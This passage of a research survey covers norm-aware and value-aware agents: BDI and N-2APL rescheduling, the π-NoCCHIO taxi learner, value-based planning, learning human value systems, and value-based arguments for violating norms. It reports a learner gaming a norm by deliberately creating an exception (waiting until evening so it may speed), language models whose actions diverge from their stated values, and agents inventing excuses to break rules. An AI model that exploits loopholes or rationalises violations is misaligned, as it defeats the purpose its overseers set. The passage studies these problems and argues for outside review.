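However, the agent checks compliance when it selects a plan, and it has already selected this one. The new ban can still affect later steps if the programmer wrote them as subgoals, because a BDI agent chooses a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. For example, the agent can take the flood into account if "find shelter for the residents" is a subgoal. If the plan fixed area 4 as the destination from the start, the agent needs some other mechanism to interrupt the plan.

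In N-2APL, a new obligation can make the agent reschedule all its plans, including those under way. The algorithm counts only the time a plan still needs, so a nearly finished plan is easier to keep than one that has barely begun. But the agent may abandon even a half-finished plan if something more important needs the time.

A new prohibition has a weaker effect. Under Alechina, Dastani and Logan's rules for N-2APL, the agent computes a new schedule when it considers a new plan. If a prohibition arrives on its own, the agent stores it but continues with a plan that violates it until something else prompts a new schedule. A programmer could fix this by making every new prohibition trigger the scheduling algorithm.

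The plans of Shams and colleagues fix the time of every action in advance. They can account for norms that the agent's own actions will activate, but if the norms change unexpectedly, the agent has to plan again.

### A learning agent with a supervisor

The agents described so far choose among plans written by a person or computed by a planner, but a reinforcement learner has no such plans. Alcaraz proposes a design called π-NoCCHIO, which reports norm violations to the learner separately from its reward, so that it can distinguish them from other losses.

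A component called the judge, which contains models of several stakeholders, determines the violations. Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on the road beside a half-empty car park, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The model of the taxi company supplies the exception that the vehicle is a taxi. The model of the police supplies the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats the process with the remaining arguments. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the exception fails, the ban applies, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. If two stakeholders' arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can determine which argument the judge accepts.

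From these signals, the agent learns two estimates for each action: the future reward and the future number of violations. To choose an action, it first keeps those with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi that wants to pick up a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
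|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. If each violation simply subtracted 30 points, stopping on the road would score 70 and be the best choice. Alcaraz does not use such penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them.

The rule can be too strict when an action carries only a slight risk of a violation, so a second version allows a margin, δ. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under the strict rule, the agent chooses the first action. With δ = 0.3, it also considers the second and chooses it for its higher reward.

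Because the agent estimates future violations, it can accept a small violation now to avoid a worse one later. An agent whose supervisor only filters out illegal actions never learns what those actions lead to, so it has no basis for choosing the least bad one when every action is illegal.

Alcaraz tested both versions on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, and the last two norms have exceptions. Training took two million steps. In the basic environment, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points a compliant taxi could earn. It lost the other two because one of the exceptions depended on the time of day, and the taxi could not tell exactly when morning would end.

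In a second environment, where time before the pick-up carried no penalty, the taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation. In a third, the speed limit sometimes applied even when an exception would normally have lifted it, and the taxi complied. In the fourth, a taxi allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict version.

The third environment also tested whether people can change the status of a norm after training. An operator can tell the agent that a norm definitely applies, that it does not apply, or that the agent should follow what it learned from the judge. The agent adapts at once because it was trained with all three settings. But the operator cannot add a new norm or change the content of an old one, because the agent has not learned how to respond to such changes.

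These experiments show that the design works on a small grid with three norms. They compare only two versions of the design, so they do not show whether it outperforms other ways of teaching norms to a learner.

### Norm avoidance

The taxi got a perfect score in the second environment by creating its own excuse for speeding. A taxi that carries a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast, without violating any norm.

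In what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, an agent formally complies with a norm but defeats its purpose by exploiting a loophole, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners were allowed outside to walk their dogs. Another example would be thawing one more vaccine dose than needed at closing time.

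On Alcaraz's account, using an exception is legitimate, rather than avoidance, if something outside the agent's control created the exception and the agent cannot reach its goal by a compliant route. It can also be legitimate if the agent created the exception while pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise.

To apply this idea, the agent has to recognise when it is responsible for an exception. Alcaraz counts it as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception likelier than some other available action would have. Three methods use this test, and Alcaraz tried them on six small cases:

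- *Lex* first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward. It behaved correctly in four cases. In one of the others, an obstacle blocked the road, and the car drove on the pavement although there was a detour.
- *Lex-C* also tries to reach as many goals as possible and prefers the most compliant route to them. It took the detour and got five cases right.
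- *Lex-O* also excuses an exception that the agent created on a compliant route to another goal. It got all six right.

An agent that only maximised reward got one case right. The right answer is debatable in the case where *Lex-C* and *Lex-O* differ. In that case, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool, and it meets this condition by giving some of its share to its neighbours. Alcaraz thinks the agent should then buy, but suggests *Lex-C* for anyone who disagrees.

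Each case is a tiny world without chance events, built to represent one combination of the factors in the definition. The perfect score therefore shows that *Lex-O* implements the definition, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a large or unpredictable environment.

The last two methods also depend on which goals the designer lists. In two of the cases, a tram can wait at a stop to take on more passengers, which makes it late, and a late tram is allowed to speed. If serving more passengers is not a listed goal, the tram should leave on time. If it is, the tram may wait, but should then make up the delay with a shorter stop later instead of speeding. Leaving out a legitimate goal makes the agent too cautious, while listing too many lets it justify actions it should avoid.

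### Computing costs and the programmer's work

N-2APL stays fast only because of several restrictions. For example, its prohibitions have no deadlines. If they did, the agent would have to work out when each prohibition ends and which plans it could postpone until then, and no fast method is known for this scheduling problem. The programmer also has to supply the duration of every plan, and N-2APL assumes these durations are fixed and known in advance. In the reaction report example, a six-minute error would make the agent miss its deadline.

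The approach of Shams and colleagues needs an argument graph for every possible plan, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with their length. Deciding whether at least one of the relevant labellings marks an argument as "in" is also NP-complete in general, although the graph for a single plan with a few goals and norms is small.

The judge in π-NoCCHIO evaluates arguments with a simpler method that takes polynomial time. Alcaraz reports an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph of about 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. Most of the computation happens during training, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor for the taxi grid. The agent doesn't need the judge after training. This saves time and keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. Investigators can reconnect the judge after an accident to find out which norms applied.

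However, someone has to write those arguments and specify how to extract facts such as "parking space nearby" from the agent's observations. Alcaraz's ARIA algorithm learns an argument graph from past decisions. On a set of dilemmas about whom a car should spare, its graphs predicted 98.4 per cent of the decisions correctly. ARIA finds only the exceptions to a norm, so the norm itself has to come from another source.

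All these designs also need some measure of how much each norm matters. In N-2APL, the programmer ranks the goals and sanctions. *Normative KGP Agents*, which adds norms to another agent model, has the programmer write a theory of priorities that determines whether the agent commits to its personal goals or to those that come from norms. Shams and colleagues assume a ranking of goals and norms, and π-NoCCHIO puts compliance first by design. In Criado Pacheco's n-BDI architecture, the agent itself works out its willingness to comply from its interests, expectations and emotions. But none of these rankings includes the reason for a norm, so a physician agent that ranks the ban on vaccinating relatives first cannot recognise the last dose as a special case.

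## Representing values and choosing actions by them

To recognise the last dose as a special case, the physician agent would need to represent values such as health and fairness and work out how far each action promotes them.

### Norms as limits, values as quantities

Sileno and Zurek use norms to limit an agent's options and values to choose among those that remain. The norms determine the acceptable region AR, which is the set of acceptable combinations of state and action, and v(s, a) is the degree to which action a promotes a value in state s. The agent takes the best action within the region:

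a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

Here, argmax means the action with the highest v. If several values matter, the agent first combines them into one quantity, for example a weighted sum.

Suppose the last dose is about to expire, a colleague's relative is present, and a patient on tomorrow's list might arrive in time if someone phones now. With invented figures, the options might look like this:

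| Action | Health | Fairness | Total, equal weights | Total, health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to the relative | 10 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
| Phone the patient | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Let the dose expire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the agent phones the patient whether or not vaccinating relatives is banned. If health counts double and there is no ban, the agent gives the dose to the relative. The ban removes that option from the acceptable region, so an agent that respects it still phones the patient and would not choose the relative under any weighting.

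If an agent has no norms, its acceptable region contains every action. An agent without values has v = 0 everywhere and can take any acceptable action. Designers can turn values into norms by obliging the agent to take the best action in each state or by forbidding every action whose value falls below a threshold. Sileno and Zurek regard law as partly a collection of such thresholds. Converting values into norms loses information, because a threshold of 5, for example, treats an action worth 4 and an action worth −100 as the same kind of violation.

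Values can also help when norms conflict. If the centre obliges its staff to use every thawed dose and the patient doesn't answer the phone, no acceptable action is left, so the agent has to suspend a norm. Sileno and Zurek let this choice depend on the values at stake in the particular state. One option they mention is to override a norm only if the gain in value exceeds a threshold. With equal weights, giving the dose to the relative is worth 6 more than letting it expire, so a threshold of 5 would permit it but a threshold of 8 would not. They only sketch this idea and do not specify how to set the threshold.

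### Values in a BDI agent

To use the formula, somebody must already have assigned numbers to v. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues describe how a BDI agent could get these numbers from annotations on its plans. Their example is a care robot that chooses and serves a meal for an elderly user.

One reason to use values instead of a separate criterion for each task is consistency. Someone trying to lose weight may still eat cake on a birthday but would do better to walk to the shop than drive, and the same value, health, bears on both decisions.

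The model draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people share a basic set of values but rank them differently. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values motivate similar conduct and values on opposite sides conflict. For instance, achievement and benevolence conflict when an employer increases profits by paying low wages. Cranefield and colleagues therefore require that conflicting values never both be important at the same time, and leave the programmer to choose numbers that satisfy this.

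A tree connects the values to the robot's work. The robot's main value, supporting the user, is at the top and branches into three abstract values from Schwartz's theory: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. These branch into concrete values such as the user's health or wealth, and each concrete value leads to a goal, such as serving a healthy meal.

Each value v has a fixed target, T(v), and a current level of satisfaction, S(v). Plans raise or lower S(v), and it decays over time if nothing promotes the value. For example, a user who has gone without coffee for a long time wants it more urgently. The paper does not specify how fast S(v) decays. An abstract value decays only when all the values below it do.

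The current importance of a value depends on the gap between its target and its level:

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

The salience, sal(v, g), measures how much the value v matters to the goal g. The function f squares the gap between the value's level and its target, or returns zero if the level has reached the target. A gap of 50 therefore counts 25 times as much as a gap of 10, which directs the agent towards the values furthest below their targets. Wealth can have a high salience but no current importance if the user has enough money. The agent looks for the combination of plans that leaves the lowest total importance across all values.

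### Choosing the meal

The robot can order pizza from a local shop or a multinational chain, heat a frozen meal, or make toast. Adding up the paper's annotations gives the effect of each choice:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

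The health and sustainability figures for local pizza are averages over good and bad weather, which are equally likely. Eating the pizza lowers health by 5, but good weather allows a walk to the shop, which adds 4. The walk adds 10 to sustainability, and driving in bad weather adds 7.

In the paper's main case, all four values have the same salience and a target of 100. Their current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza, but their formula gives a different answer. After a frozen meal, the levels would be 120, 60, 73 and 35. Desire is above its target and adds nothing, so the total is:

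40² + 27² + 65² = 6,554

The total is 7,641 for toast, 9,521 for local pizza and 11,150 for chain pizza, so the solver should choose the frozen meal. Changing the salience would not put local pizza ahead of the frozen meal, because desire stays above its target whatever the user eats and the frozen meal is better for each of the other three values. So either the printed numbers or the printed formula must differ from what the solver used.

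The solver chose the frozen meal when all four values were equally important, which fits the formula if the gaps are equal too. When wealth mattered somewhat more and sustainability not at all, it chose chain pizza, which the paper explains by the lower cost. But a frozen meal is cheaper still, so the user's desire for pizza must also have affected the choice. When wealth outweighed everything else, the solver chose toast.

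Finding the choice took about 0.23 seconds in the main case, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints. Cranefield and colleagues leave the method's scalability to future work.

The robot has no norms to comply with or violate, and it never makes or revises any. Cranefield and colleagues note that people often choose norms based on their values, but they do not model this. So although the robot reasons about values, it cannot recognise norms, which Kampik and colleagues expect even a norm-aware agent to do.

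### Weighing several people's values

Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, argue that an agent without norms would need a complete understanding of values to make morally correct decisions, and that such an understanding is hard to achieve. Their agents have both norms and values, and consider everyone a decision affects.

In their example, a phone app decides who can see the location of its user, a student named Frank. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to share his location when he is away from home. He meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Sharing Frank's location would also reveal Harold's, which Harold has forbidden Frank to share publicly. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold cares most about privacy.

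The app uses VIKOR, an existing method for decisions with several criteria. For each person and value, it calculates how far an action falls short of the best available option, from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and multiplies this by the value's weight. S is the sum of these shortfalls and R is the largest single one. The app then combines the two:

Q = k (S − S*) / (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) (R − R*) / (R⁻ − R*)

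The star marks the lowest figure among the options, and the minus sign the highest. The number k determines how much the total counts compared with the largest shortfall. The lowest Q wins. With k = 0.5, the results are:

| Share with | Frank's shortfall | Harold's shortfall | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

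The app shares the location with Grace only, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. Sharing with everyone has the lowest total shortfall, and the app would choose it if k were above 0.75.

Ajmeri and colleagues include R because of the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. However, R measures the largest loss on a single value, while Rawls was concerned with how people fare overall. When the app shares with Grace only, Frank loses on three values, for a total shortfall of 5. Under the other two options, nobody's total exceeds 4. If the app compared people's total shortfalls, sharing with Grace only would be the least fair choice.

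Norms affect this calculation only through the agent's estimate of how far an action promotes each value, which depends partly on whether the action complies with the norms and what sanctions might follow. Other considerations can therefore outweigh a prohibition, which is impossible in Sileno and Zurek's formula. Treating Harold's prohibition as a hard limit could also affect the choice between the two remaining options. VIKOR measures each shortfall relative to the options available, so once public sharing is ruled out, sharing with common friends and sharing only with Grace both score 0.5.

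Ajmeri and colleagues tested the method in a simulated society of 580 agents, based on a survey of 58 university students. The agents moved between eight places, such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre, and decided each time who could see their users' locations. Three simpler rules served for comparison:

| Rule | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
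|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the main user's preferences | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Choose the most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

The fairness score is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off users is smaller. Elessar also had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness in societies where most people were cautious, careful or casual about privacy. In the casual society, the majority rule gave a slightly higher average experience than Elessar, 1.387 compared with 1.383.

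The agents chose their actions using the same table of utilities that determined the scores, so the experiment shows that the method improves the worst case when the agents know what everyone values. An app that had to guess Harold's preferences might do worse, and people could exaggerate their preferences to get their way.

### Definitions of value-awareness

In much of the earlier work on moral agents, values are labels that programmers attach to actions or plans. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that such labels play no real part in the agent's reasoning. The care robot's numbers do affect its choices, but the objection still partly applies. The robot's program records that toast lowers health by 10, but not what health is, so the robot cannot evaluate a meal that nobody has annotated.

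Montes and colleagues call an agent value-aware if it explicitly represents what its values mean in practice and can use that representation to interpret the state of the system. They represent a value as goals that depend on the context. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and recognition for equal work, while at home it might mean dividing the housework evenly.

An agent can achieve such a goal to a greater or lesser degree, and a threshold sets how much is enough. Suppose an agent measures economic equality as 1 minus the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. At a Gini index of 0.3, the goal is satisfied to a degree of 0.7. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would try to reduce inequality, while one with a threshold of 0.6 would leave things as they are. Like the care robot, this agent stops pursuing a value once it reaches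 a sufficient level, but unlike the robot, it can measure equality in situations its programmer never considered, including those that a proposed norm would bring about.

The paper makes a proposal but does not implement it. It assumes that human designers give the agents their values, but does not address how the designers should choose those values.

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets a broader standard. A value-aware system must identify and understand a human's value system, act in accordance with it, and use it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. A value system here means a person's values and their relative importance. Kampik and colleagues' definition omits learning a person's values and explaining behaviour but includes taking part in making norms, so a system could be value-aware under one definition and not the other. Osman describes research on value-based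 explanations as underdeveloped. Cranefield and colleagues present such explanations as a main advantage of using values, but leave the mechanism to future work.

People may use the same name for a value but disagree about its meaning. Osman notes that income inequality alone has many formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. In a study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, Osman and others therefore ask doctors what four principles of medical ethics mean in practice: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. The doctors indicate which principles the treatment promotes or undermines in each of a set of patient cases. An algorithm will then search for the formulas that best reproduce their judgements.

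### Learning values from comparisons and behaviour

The hospital study uses what *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the bottom-up approach, in which a system derives values from data about people. The top-down approach starts from an existing ethical framework and is more transparent. The bottom-up approach avoids specifying everything in advance but can pick up biases from the data.

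*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides bottom-up learning into two tasks: finding out what each value means in a given setting, and finding out how much weight a person gives to each value. The paper illustrates the difference with a driver who can take a short route through a congested city centre or a longer one on the highway. The scores are negative because they represent costs:

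| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway because it saves so much fuel, even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency counts double. The weights mean little without the units, because if the same travel times were measured in units a tenth as large, the efficiency scores would be −18 and −21, and the same weights would favour the city route.

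For the first task, experts compare pairs of routes with respect to one value at a time and indicate how much better one is than the other. The method expresses each comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

A is a route's score for that value, and τ and τ′ are the two routes. For sustainability, comparing the city route with the highway gives y = 0.31, where 0.5 would mean they were equally good. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the experts' comparisons.

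The second task uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. The algorithm searches for weights under which a rational agent would behave as that person does.

One test used simulated firefighters with two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives whatever the consequences. The algorithm recovered the weights they gave these values to within 0.002. In the other test, simulated drivers chose routes on part of Shanghai's road network based on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced their choice of routes, but not always their weights. For drivers with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

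The error arose because roads with short travel times also tended to have low fuel consumption, so different weights could explain the same routes. The learned weights still predicted 95 per cent of these drivers' preferences between random pairs of routes. But an explanation based on these weights would wrongly credit the driver with concern for the environment. The error could also affect the choice of route if the link between time and fuel weakened, for example because the driver bought an electric car.

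Both tests were easier than learning from real people. The experts' comparisons were simulated and free of errors, with 10,000 pairs for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. For the second task, the algorithm had the agents' complete decision rules instead of a sample of their behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for groups of people with similar priorities instead of learning separate weights for each person. They assume that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how they weight the values. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns each agent to the group whose weights best match its preferences, then updates the weights and the meanings of the values. It also tries out the resulting behaviour and has the agents compare the outcomes,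 because comparisons of arbitrary behaviour may reveal little about which of several good options people prefer.

In a simpler version of the firefighter scenario, 15 simulated agents had five different value systems. The algorithm found only four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. The groups' weights still reproduced 96.8 per cent of the agents' preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for an earlier method. In a driving scenario, 28 agents had 14 value systems. The algorithm found four to six groups, which reproduced 90.8 per cent of preferences, compared with 89.0 per cent for the earlier method. Its learned model of comfort was the least accurate, matching only about 75 per cent of the agents' comparisons on that value.

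Even after people are divided into groups, the groups would still have to agree on which values a shared system should follow. These methods also assume that people act on their values. People often do not, so a system that learns from their behaviour may mistake a habit or a weakness for something they care about.

### Stated and enacted values in language models

The care robot's values are part of the calculation that selects its plan. A language model can describe its values when asked, but nothing in its design guarantees that they influence its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that six language models stated with the actions they chose when those values were at stake. The actions often did not match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

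Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether a model acts more consistently if it reasons about its values first. They used 4,941 situations in which a user asks for advice. For each situation, the model first indicated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then gave advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another language model identified the values in the advice.

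The researchers scored the match between stated values and advice on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score about 0.3. They used all the situations for GPT-4o and compared four models on a sample of 500:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

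Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models and slightly better in Gemini. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later stages of training, which reward socially acceptable answers, may suppress the more self-interested values.

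The low scores probably overstate the gap. The scoring counts a mismatch whenever a model indicates that its advice should encourage a value and the advice doesn't mention it. A short answer can hardly cover every value the model indicated, so some mismatches may only reflect brevity. The model that identified the values also didn't always agree with human annotators, which would lower the scores. These problems affect both kinds of advice, so they are less likely to explain why reasoning made the match worse. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and two of the other models are small, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. The study also tested only advice to users, and an agent that acts through tools may behave differently.

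Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding language-model agents that compare the values in a text with a target profile and rewrite the text where the two differ. Rewriting the final advice improved the match more, and more reliably, than correcting the preceding reasoning. Like the filters for norm-unaware agents, the more effective method corrects the output and leaves the model's deliberation unchanged.

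## Judging a norm by the values it serves

The care robot and the location app use values to choose actions, but an agent can also use values to judge norms. In a single case, it can work out whether following a norm would serve the norm's purpose, and violate the norm if following it would not. It can also calculate how well a set of norms serves a value over time, which helps to decide which norms to adopt.

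### Why blocking and fixed rules can fail

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that agents in open systems must be able to recognise when to violate a norm. Their example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a rule against vehicles in a park. If the park's managers enforce it with bollards, they can prove that no vehicle will get in. But if someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also block the ambulance, and a rule meant to keep park users safe puts one of them in danger.

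A written rule without bollards has a similar problem. An ambulance driver who always follows rules has a duty to give medical help and a duty to keep vehicles out, and neither rule specifies which takes priority. Sanctions can make this worse by giving the driver a reason to stay outside. The managers could waive the sanction, but they would first have to agree that the violation was justified, as Bench-Capon and Modgil point out in *When and How to Violate Norms*. The cases of Gandhi and Mandela show that authorities often don't agree.

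Designers can write an exception for ambulances, but the list of exceptions has no end, and they can cover only the cases they think of. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this problem with the rule that birds fly, which fails for penguins, injured birds and birds with their feet in concrete. They accept that blocking or fixed rules may be adequate in a closed system that is simple enough to model completely.

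On this view, which follows the philosopher R. M. Hare, norms are the stored results of earlier thinking, and agents should not reconsider every norm every time. An agent relies on the norm in ordinary cases and thinks afresh in unusual ones, and its conclusion can become an exception to the norm in future cases. American courts developed the automobile exception to the constitutional limits on searches in this way.

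### From circumstances to a value

To think afresh, the agent uses an argument scheme, which is a template for arguments that hold unless someone raises a good objection. The scheme comes from Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, and has four premises and a conclusion:

- The present circumstances are R.
- Action A would lead to new circumstances S.
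- S would achieve goal G.
- Achieving G would promote value V.
- So the agent should do A.

Atkinson and colleagues use an example to explain why they separate S, G and V. Someone in Liverpool plans to take a train to London to see a friend before the friend leaves for Australia. S is being in London on time, G is seeing the friend, and V is friendship. Driving to London would also achieve S. Meeting at Heathrow Airport would achieve G without S, and a phone call might be enough for V. An agent that represented only S would never consider phoning.

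In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that can produce objections. Seven are about facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated results. Two are about whether the goal promotes the value and whether the value is legitimate. Three are about other ways to reach the same circumstances, goal or value. Four are about side effects and missed opportunities, such as whether the action would harm another value. The last is about whether other agents' actions could change the result.

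Each objection becomes an argument that attacks the original one. As in the planner of Shams and colleagues, an attack can fail because of the agent's preferences, but here the preferences are between values. An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attack. For instance, if Sarah can't afford a holiday after buying a new car, that objection to the car succeeds unless she ranks the value the car serves above the value the holiday serves. Statements of fact have the value "truth", which every agent must rank first, so an agent cannot dismiss a fact because it would prefer a different one.

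Once the ranking is fixed, the agent can find the acceptable arguments in polynomial time, and there is only one solution as long as no arguments with the same value attack each other in a cycle. It is harder to find out whether any ranking would make a given argument acceptable, which is an NP-complete problem.

### Driving on the wrong side of the road

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the scheme to the British law that drivers must keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks the agent's lane, another car is approaching, and both vehicles can stop in time. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 combinations. The main ones are:

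| The agent | The other car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Any action | The agent hits the obstacle and loses progress and safety |
| Stops | Continues | The agent loses progress |
| Changes lane | Stops | The other car loses progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | Head-on collision; both lose progress and safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Any action | Pedestrians are at risk |

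If the agent obeys the law, it loses at least progress, one of the values the law serves. Changing lane avoids this loss but is safe only if the other driver stops. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most drivers to wait. If no car is approaching, however, changing lane puts nobody at risk, so it is better than both waiting and mounting the pavement. The agent therefore uses this reasoning to decide both whether and how to violate the norm.

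A lawyer might call passing an obstacle an exception to the law, not a violation of it. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately ignore this distinction and count any departure from the main rule as a violation. The distinction matters for their argument, because designers could easily foresee a blocked lane and write the exception themselves. The example shows that reasoning about values can reproduce a sensible exception, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could cope with a situation nobody had foreseen. They also worked the example out by hand instead of testing it on a running agent.

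### The last dose as an argument

In the case of the last dose, with only a colleague's relative present, the physician agent could consider five arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the dose to the relative, so that one more person is protected | Health | – |
| 2. This would favour a colleague's family | Fairness | 1 |
| 3. The dose would otherwise go to waste, so nobody on the list loses by it | Truth | 2 |
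| 4. Phone a patient on tomorrow's list, who could have the dose instead | Health | 1 |
| 5. No such patient can arrive in time | Truth | 4 |

If arguments 3 and 5 are true, they defeat the two objections, and the agent should give the dose to the relative regardless of how it ranks health and fairness. If a patient lives five minutes away, argument 5 is false and no longer defeats argument 4. Argument 4 then defeats argument 1 under any ranking, because both are based on health. In that case, the agent should phone the patient and comply with the ban.

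The ranking matters if argument 3 does not fully refute argument 2. One might say that fairness also requires staff not to profit from their position, even when nobody else loses, in which case argument 2 stands. An agent that ranks health above fairness then gives the dose anyway, while one that ranks fairness higher, or has no preference, lets it expire.

The ranking orders the values but ignores how much of each is at stake. An agent that ranks health first would therefore accept serious favouritism for a tiny gain in health. Sileno and Zurek's formula avoids this problem by using quantities. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave the question of how strongly an action promotes a value to future work.

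### Can such an agent excuse any violation?

An agent that may break norms for good reasons might be able to justify any action. It could do so even with the facts right, because its conclusion also depends on which values it connects with each action. Bench-Capon and Modgil's own discussion of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper illustrates this. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper asks the ant for food.

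If refusing the grasshopper food only preserves the ant's pleasure, the ant has to rank its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which Bench-Capon and Modgil consider selfish. They then add the value of justice, which a refusal promotes because the grasshopper chose not to work. If justice ranks above the grasshopper's life, the ant is right to refuse. They also consider mercy, which would favour giving the food if it ranks above justice, as it seems to in the parable of the Prodigal Son. Only the values and their ranking change between these cases, not the events. Bench-Capon and Modgil are exploring how different societies might justify their norms, but an agent could use the same method to make excuses.

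Even an honest agent may make too many mistakes if justified violations are rare. Suppose that violating a norm is right in five cases out of 1,000. The agent recognises four of these, but also wrongly sees a justification in 1 per cent of the other 995 cases. It then violates the norm about 14 times, about ten of them wrongly. This may be acceptable if the four justified violations save lives and the ten mistakes only cause inconvenience. If a single wrongful violation could be a disaster, blocking violations altogether is the better choice.

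Bench-Capon and Modgil's main answer to the problem is that designers should give agents a ranking of values that is acceptable in the society where they will act, rather than let agents choose their own. Court decisions are one source, since researchers have written programs that search for the ranking that best explains a set of cases. Fables and parables are another, because people tell them to teach a ranking. Some rankings are unacceptable, such as one that lets the ant refuse to pay for songs it requested even though it has plenty of food.

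This limits an agent's excuses, but several rankings may fit the same cases. If the harvest fails after the ant has promised to pay for the songs, the ant must either starve or break its promise, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think it could justify either. An agent can also learn a bad ranking from its sources. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention that Victorian England transported people for stealing food, so an agent that learned from those cases might put property above survival.

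Even with a socially acceptable ranking, an agent can still attach convenient values to its actions. The critical questions about whether a goal promotes a value, and whether the value is legitimate, are meant to catch this, but they work better if someone other than the agent asks them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that in persuasion, the listener's ranking determines which arguments succeed. If the physician agent has to justify its decision to a supervisor, an argument that succeeds only under the agent's own ranking will fail. The supervisor can also check the premises, such as whether any patient lived nearby.

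When there is no time to ask, as in the ambulance case, the review has to come afterwards. The possibility of a sanction discourages poor excuses, though it may also discourage some justified violations. An outside check seems especially important for language models, since citing a deadline sharply reduced compliance in Okamoto and colleagues' tests.

### Scoring a set of norms

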